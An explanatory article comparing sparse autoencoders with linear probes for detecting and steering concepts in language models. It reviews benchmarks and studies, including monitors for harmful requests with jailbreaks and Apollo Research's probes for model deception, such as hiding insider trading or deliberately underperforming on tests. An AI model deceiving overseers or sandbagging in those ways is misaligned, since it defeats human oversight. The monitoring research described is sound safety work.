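# Sparse Autoencoders Against Simple Probes, and the Case for Using Them to Discover Unknown Concepts

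## What are linear probes and sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many separate units that people can often describe in words. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that uses the same activity to predict whether the input has one chosen property, such as being in French. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs were worse than probes at detecting properties chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that SAEs are good for finding properties that nobody knew to look for.

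### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often use for experiments, the list has 512 numbers, so each activation is a point in 512-dimensional space.

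A concept, in what follows, is a property of an input that people can describe in words and that is either present or absent, such as mentioning a dog. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on measure how strongly each concept is present, then the activation h is roughly a weighted sum:

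h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts work this way, and the strong form is that all of them do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes counterexamples to the strong form in some models. There is also evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret it.

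A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so an activation could carry at most 512 concepts if each needed a direction perpendicular to all the rest. But the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that networks use these directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts then interfere with one another, because measuring how far an activation points along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other active concept. This interference stays low when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are present in any one input.

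Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five input features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The data was synthetic, and the researchers were unsure how far the result carries over to real networks.

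Superposition would explain why neurons, the single numbers in an activation, make poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers at many different points: the probes take readings and leave the network as it was. For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe is

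p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the dot product of the weights w and the activation h, which multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others. The fitted w is a direction in activation space. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

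To train a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept and collects labeled examples. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell whether an athlete plays basketball. For this task, a researcher collects the names of basketball players and other athletes, runs the language model on each name, saves the activation at the last token, and fits the probe to these activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 training examples per task.

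A probe's good score shows that a linear classifier can read the information, but not that the network uses it. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for basketball players gives two players scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other athletes 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a basketball player with one of the other athletes, and the probe ranks three of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't require choosing a cutoff between "no" and "yes".

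A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If all the French texts in the training set are about cooking, a probe for French may have learned to detect recipes instead. Researchers therefore also run out-of-distribution tests, on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into another language for some tasks and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others.

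### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs neither a chosen concept nor labels. Its training data are activations, in large numbers, and its task is to rebuild each one from a short selection out of a long list of units. These units are called latents. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a table of weights U, adds constants b, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The result z holds one number per latent, its strength on this input. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of D, by that latent's strength, then adds up the results and a constant c. The sum ĥ is the reconstruction of h.

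With more latents than dimensions, there are usually many ways to rebuild the same activation, so the training has to favour those that use few latents. One method is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The other common method, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each input, setting the rest to zero.

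Each latent does much the same arithmetic as a probe, taking a dot product with the activation and adding a constant. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one concept, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations in full, which takes far more data. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, and the SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so 34 million latents does not mean that the model has 34 million concepts.

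A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that predicts a network component's output from its input, so its latents describe a step in the computation. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three concepts and two dimensions. Let the directions point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

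w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose only the first concept is present, with strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, since neither of those concepts is present. ReLU sets them to zero, so only the first latent stays active, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is the original activation. Without ReLU, the decoder would return (3, 0).

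The strengths 3, 1 and 1 also rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, because the second and third directions together cancel one unit of the first. Both answers therefore have the same reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty favors the sparse one, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 5. The penalty also lowers the best strength for the first latent to 2 − λ/2, slightly below the true value. TopK does not have this effect.

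In this example, the scheme becomes inaccurate when more than one concept is present. If the first two concepts both have strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the right two latents are active but at half strength. If the first concept stays at 2 and the second has strength 0.5, the second's dot product is −0.5 and ReLU sets it to 0. If all three concepts are equally strong, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no concept is present.

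*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same three directions with red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane, so no decoding method can tell them apart. Salmon contains all three components, so limiting each colour to at most two rules it out, and each point then stands for only one colour. An SAE relies on sparsity to rule out alternative decodings in the same way. If the concepts in a real activation are not sparse, there may be no unique answer to recover.

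### Labels for latents, and probes built on them

A latent has no label after training, so someone has to look at the texts that activate it to learn what it responds to. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, researchers leave this to a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of automatic labelling in which the language model reads samples of text that activate the latent and writes a description. The model then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activation strengths.

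The scores vary widely. Among the first five latents of one SAE, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label. On average, the latents scored higher than single neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in the later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. A low score is hard to interpret because the problem may be the latent or the language model's description of it.

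A probe can also take latents as its input, and a k-sparse probe may use only k of them. To choose the k latents, Kantamneni and colleagues compared each latent's mean strength on training examples with the concept to its mean strength on those without, and kept the k latents with the largest differences in either direction. They then fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the strengths of those latents. They mostly used 16 latents when they wanted a probe that people could read and 128 when they wanted accuracy.

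It was reasonable to expect this to work. If a handful of latents stand for real concepts, a probe restricted to those latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set. It should then do well when there are few training examples or when the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs.

### What researchers hoped for

The largest hope for SAEs is that they could help to list all of a model's concepts, and it is older than the first SAEs on language models. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, but that nobody knew how to show this. Showing that something is *nowhere* in a network requires a list of everything in it. They thought a complete list of the model's concepts would be a large step towards such claims, and would also help to catch "unknown unknowns", meaning safety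 problems that nobody had anticipated. Probes cannot supply the list, since each one covers a concept that somebody has already named.

Bricken and colleagues added more practical uses in 2023. With a good decomposition, engineers could monitor a network for a particular latent, change its behaviour predictably by turning latents up or down (steering), and show which properties of an input led to a given output.

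Templeton and colleagues then showed in 2024 that the method worked on a large commercial model. They found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Other latents responded to security holes in code, lying, flattery and the pursuit of power, and changing the strength of such latents changed what the model wrote. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can know about lies without telling them. They also said that their list of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it matched the model's real computations.

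In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority after Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes. In the discussion that followed, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, called the initial hopes for SAEs "very ambitious". People had wanted SAEs to find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought many had been excited because they saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model. Marks had expected less. He treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version of it should already be useful.

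## How well did sparse autoencoders detect known concepts?

AI developers may want to detect when a user asks for help with a weapon or when a model lies. Linear probes already offered a way to do this with little compute. Researchers tested whether probes on SAE latents could do it as well or better.

### Anthropic's early test

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested this at Anthropic on harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic prompts, once with raw activations and once with SAE latents, and compared them on other synthetic prompts and on a set they called "human". They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data so the latents would represent the subject in more detail.

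Each token has its own activation, so a classifier for whole prompts has to turn many activations into one list of numbers. It can use only the last token, whose activation can carry information about everything before it, or it can use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than its latents.

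The latents had their clearest advantage on very unfamiliar text. The researchers translated one of the synthetic sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these translations, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the residual alone, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This classifier did about as well as the others, though the residual should have been useless if the SAE had captured everything relevant. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they guessed that it was the L1 penalty, which makes every latent a little too weak and so leaves a trace of each concept in the residual.

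Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and they recommended raw activations as a strong baseline wherever accuracy matters most. Some researchers have since summarised the study as a narrow win for SAEs, and others as a win for raw activations. Both summaries have some basis, because the better method depended on the test set.

### 113 tasks and a quiver of arrows

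Kantamneni and Engels were optimistic at first too. After a two-week research sprint, they published a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative".

The full study by Kantamneni and colleagues covers 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some are easy, such as telling whether a piece of code is in Python. Others are hard, such as telling whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts for each task and saved the last token's activation at layer 20. They then trained five kinds of classifier on these raw activations:

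- logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe
- logistic regression on only the few directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a new example according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, taken from three Gemma Scope SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

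With so many SAE probes to choose from, a researcher who reported only the best test score for each task would find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available, and called this test the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data held back from training, then scored that method on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes added, and measured the gain as the difference between the two test scores.

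The difference can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.93 on the validation data and 0.92 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. A practitioner who has both will choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and will get a test score of 0.90 instead of 0.92.

Under normal conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, since an ordinary probe works well when data is plentiful. They expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions.

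They made the tasks harder in three ways. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% to test class imbalance, and flipped up to half of the training labels to test label noise. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting.

The procedure chose SAE probes more often in some of these conditions, for up to 40 tasks. With very few training examples, this was mostly because several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke such ties in favor of an SAE probe. They could not use the quiver for label noise because the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

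The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, and another layer might have suited the SAE probes better. But they chose the number of latents and the type of SAE partly by looking at test scores, which gave SAE probes a small unfair advantage. Having several SAE probes in the quiver also raises the risk that one of them does well on the validation data by luck. The result does not depend on the quiver, though, because the baseline still did better on average when the researchers compared it directly with the best SAE probe.

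Probes did better with more latents, and with SAEs that keep more latents active at once. Both choices also make a probe harder to interpret, and interpretability is what makes SAEs attractive. The researchers compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and again found no average benefit from SAE probes, although the probes did well on a few individual tasks. They published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 with the same conclusion, but said they could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

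Researchers now use the 113 tasks to compare SAEs with one another. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent for each task had an average AUROC of 0.791, and the best five together averaged 0.859. A single latent is therefore often a fair detector of a concept chosen in advance, but rarely an excellent one.

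### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran out-of-distribution tests on eight tasks, with 300 test examples for each, and found that SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent that seemed perfect for this. Its automatic label was "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", and on English sentences it alone had an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64.

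To find out why, they translated "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's strength on each translation. It was strongest on the English phrase and did not respond to the French translation. The latent represented something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its label. Anyone who read only the label and the English score would have expected it to work in French.

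The researchers had first suspected that the probes did worse on new inputs because they relied on latents that matched accidental patterns in the training data. To check, they had a language model rank the eight strongest latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on new inputs by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, and did not help on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of inputs, so irrelevant latents could not be the main problem.

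Of the eight latents for "living room", the one that did best in French, with an AUROC of 0.648, had a label about laboratory equipment and scientific experiments. Either the label was wrong or the latent was responding to some quirk in the French test set.

The French result is compatible with Anthropic's, in which latents did better than raw activations on translated prompts. The results can differ because Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents, including any that respond to other languages, and its SAE was trained on a lot of text about the subject. The French test shows how narrow one latent can be, but not that a larger set of latents would fail in the same way.

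### Pooling over tokens

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE probes and they had not. One possibility was that Anthropic had happened to pick one of the few datasets where SAEs win. Another was that Anthropic had pooled across tokens, while their own probes read only the last token. When they repeated the comparison on a random sample of tasks, this time giving the SAE probes max-pooled latents, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

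The comparison now unfairly favored the SAE probes, which could use the whole text while the baselines still used only one token. Bricken and colleagues had also pooled their raw activations, taking the maximum of each number separately across tokens. This makes sense for latents, because a latent's highest strength shows how clearly a concept appears somewhere in the text. A single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way worked poorly.

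They built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to rely on:

score = a₁(h₁·v) + a₂(h₂·v) + … + aₙ(hₙ·v)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at the n tokens of the text, and v is a direction that does the same job as the weights of an ordinary probe. The numbers a₁ to aₙ are positive and add up to 1. They depend on a second direction, q, which the probe also learns. The larger hᵢ·q is, the larger aᵢ is, and the more token i counts. This is a simple version of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens.

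Both kinds of probe could now use either the last token or the whole text, whichever did better on the validation data, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

| What SAE probes used | What baselines used | Tasks won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text, by max-pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

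These percentages come from few tasks. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although Kantamneni and colleagues give the sample size as 60. If the total was 46, the drop from the second row to the third is five tasks. Still, more than half of the apparent gain from SAEs disappeared once the baseline was given the same text.

Kantamneni and colleagues raised a similar objection to a positive result by Gallifant and colleagues, who had compared pooled SAE probes only with baselines that read one token. Gallifant and colleagues also reported that reducing each latent to an on-or-off value helped, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes did worse.

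### Harmful requests and deception

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a deeper test of a single concept, whether a user intends harm. Their probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples of a different kind.

They made both sets hard on purpose. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts contained dangerous-looking text but only asked for a word count. The 3,850 test examples came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from training. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words, or one particular jailbreak, should have done badly.

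The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new kind. Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, and the best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases.

Using more latents narrowed the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues report that it took about 20 latents to fit the training examples and 5 or more to close most of the gap. The remaining gap was largest on the new kind of prompt, the opposite of what they had predicted.

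To test whether the SAE had lost relevant information, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstructions of the activations and compared it with one trained on the originals. The probe trained on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new kind, or 0.039 lower after further training of the SAE on chat data. The reconstruction combines all of the active latents, so the loss cannot come from restricting the probe to a few of them. The reconstruction was missing some of the information that the linear probe relied on.

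Max-pooling helped little here. Smith and colleagues suspected this was because the model gathers information about harmful intent at the end of the user's message, so a probe that reads the right token misses almost none of it.

The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better, so the experiment could test only whether SAEs would do about as well. It also covered only one concept. Smith and colleagues were cautious about extending the result to other tasks, though they noted that it agreed with Kantamneni and colleagues' broader study. They had also used SAE latents to find and remove misleading patterns in their training data, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

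Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied an even harder concept, deception. They worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to play either an honest or a dishonest person stating a fact, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. They then tested the probe on deception in other situations, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on a test, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They also tried SAE latents, which did worse than the linear probes according to Smith and colleagues.

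The linear probe gave higher scores to honest answers in these scenarios than to ordinary chat, so it may partly have detected that deception was relevant to the situation rather than whether the answer was deceptive. *AxBench*, a benchmark mainly about steering, also found that SAEs were not competitive with simple methods at detecting concepts.

### Results in favour of SAEs

Not every later test went against SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) reported experiments at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE had about 512,000 latents and, unlike Anthropic's, had no extra training on the subject of the tasks. Tillman and Mossing max-pooled the latents and usually gave the probe about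 1,000 of them.

SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in most of these tasks. The raw-activation probes used either the last token or a fixed rule for combining tokens. None were attention probes, which learn how to weight tokens. Attention probes removed most of the SAEs' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and it is unclear whether SAE probes would have beaten them here. The result does suggest that SAE latents can work well for detection when a probe can use many of them.

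Even so, Tillman and Mossing recommended a different method, "prompted probing", when a developer can afford to run the model again. They asked the model a question about the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. This method needed less training data than the alternatives and generalized well to new kinds of text. They recommended SAE probes when the extra computation is too expensive.

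Goodfire, an interpretability company, also reported an advantage for SAEs. It built probes to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in text from the online retailer Rakuten. SAE probes did best when the training data was synthetic and the test data came from real use, when the text was not in English, and when some labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested these conditions and found no advantage. But Goodfire's test covers only one task, and because the data is private, outsiders cannot easily check whether a stronger baseline would change the outcome.

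*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other. The studies differ in their models, how they pool tokens, how they select latents, their classifiers and their baselines. Pooling explains part of the difference in results, but the survey warns against treating it as the whole explanation. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time across all the studies.

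### Tests in 2026

Two studies from 2026 support the earlier finding that SAEs did worse than simple probes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmless prompts and attacks on language models. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. Fomin then left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.912, compared with 0.838 for a probe on SAE latents.

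The two probes used different layers, 31 for the raw activations and 27 for the latents. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because raw activations gave slightly higher accuracy at layer 27 than at layer 31. A more plausible explanation is that latents made it easier to tell which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time with latents and 89% with raw activations. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the right answer in training by recognising the dataset, and having readable inputs did not protect the SAE probe from such shortcuts.

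When an SAE probe fails on an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether the SAE is poor or the model has no simple representation of the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from concepts that the researchers chose. A perfect SAE would have one latent for each of these concepts and detect them all.

The benchmark measures F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On the 4,096 most common concepts, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had over a million labelled activations, far more than a practitioner would normally have. But the test shows that current SAEs can miss concepts even when the data contains exactly the kind of structure they are supposed to recover.

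In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse the result on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that both linear probes and SAEs can fail on new combinations of concepts. The simplest version of their test uses three concepts. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. All three concepts appear in the training data, but the encoder has never had to separate the first from the third.

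An SAE's encoder computes the latents in a single step, using weights learned from the training data. The researchers compared this with sparse coding, an older method that searches for a good sparse description of each activation from scratch. On artificial data, sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it had the true directions, but fell short when it used the directions that an SAE had learned. Many of those learned directions were substantially wrong, so a better encoder alone would not have been enough.

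They then learned new directions with sparse coding and tested the method on real language models. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method trained without labels that beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tried. However, sparse coding also failed to learn good directions when the artificial data contained a large number of concepts.

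## How well did they steer and edit models?

Detecting a concept only requires reading a model's activations, whereas steering changes them. If a latent stands for a concept, strengthening it should bring that concept into the model's text. Templeton and colleagues had changed Claude 3 Sonnet's writing this way, but until 2025 no large benchmark compared SAE steering with simpler methods, such as asking the model to mention the concept.

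### Turning up a latent

To steer with an SAE, a researcher first searches the automatic labels for a latent that matches the concept. The researcher then gives the model a prompt and, at the SAE's layer, adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to each token's activation h:

h′ = h + s·m·d

Here m is the latent's highest strength on ordinary text, and s is the steering factor, which sets how strongly to steer. The later layers use h′ instead of h, and the model produces its next token. The researcher repeats the addition for each new token in the response. Another version, clamping, sets the latent to a fixed strength instead of adding to its current one.

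The results of steering depend heavily on the steering factor. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a Gemma 2 model was steered with a latent for hair as it continued the words "She saw a". With a small factor, the model wrote about a woman in dark clothes. With a well-chosen factor, it wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, and with a large one it just repeated the word "hair".

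### The AxBench benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. It used two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of the four model-layer pairs. The concepts were automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs.

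The methods that need labelled data had 144 training examples for each concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. The examples for each concept cost less than one cent in total.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering factors. They used five of the instructions to pick the best factor and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept (c), whether it was related to the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

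score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) turned up a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning about drinking too much. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.

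The table shows Wu and colleagues' main results, averaged over the four sites. Detection is measured by AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full finetuning | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
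| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put this prompt before the instruction. Finetuning means training the model further, here on the responses that include the concept. LoRA does this with less compute by training a small set of added weights. The researchers tried full finetuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, so its figure is less certain.

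The other methods in the table each use one direction in activation space. Difference-in-means, the simplest, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a direction that works well for both detection and steering.

The SAE's average steering score of 0.165 is very low. Ratings are whole numbers, so any response without a zero rating scores at least 1. At most about one in six SAE responses therefore had no zeros, compared with at least 45% of responses steered by prompting. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the SAEs scored 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at the other. Clamping did not help, averaging 0.088.

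But the SAE steered better than the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection. Difference-in-means did better than the SAE on average but beat it on only 59% of concepts.

### What the labels did to the result

Taking the concepts from SAE labels seems to favor SAEs, because every concept comes with its own latent, but a wrong label can lower an SAE's score. Suppose a latent responds to capital letters in contracts, and its automatic label is "legal terms". When the benchmark tests for legal terms, difference-in-means learns from 72 responses that contain them, while the SAE has to use the latent for capital letters and gets a low score.

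Wu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and thought it explained at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. They also noted that the labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

They tried to correct for it by ignoring the latents' labels and choosing, for each concept, the latent that best separated the labelled training examples. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a much better detector than the latent with the matching label. But the detection test may have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted the words in the text scored 0.914.

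Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad labels could still be a cause of the low steering scores, because a good detector can be poor at steering, as the linear probe was.

### Removing knowledge and editing facts

Two studies from 2024 had already found SAEs disappointing for editing models. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models while keeping everything else. They picked latents that were often active on text about the subject and rarely on ordinary text. Setting these latents to zero did not work, so they set each one to a negative value whenever it became active.

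Intervening on a single latent could block some answers with few side effects. Removing knowledge of several topics took more latents, and the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing finetuning method. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE approach did more damage to answers about unrelated school subjects, but less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before the SAE approach could compete with finetuning.

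Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested a more delicate edit, changing which country the model places a city in without changing the continent, or the reverse. To move Toronto to Japan, for example, they ran the model on Tokyo, copied the values of some latents, and inserted them while the model was processing Toronto. If the edit worked, the model would place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They used a training procedure to choose which latents to copy.

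They compared four SAEs with two alternatives. The first was copying individual neurons, which SAEs should easily beat if they separate concepts better than neurons do. The second, which served as an upper limit, was distributed alignment search, a method that uses labelled examples to find the best directions for this particular edit.

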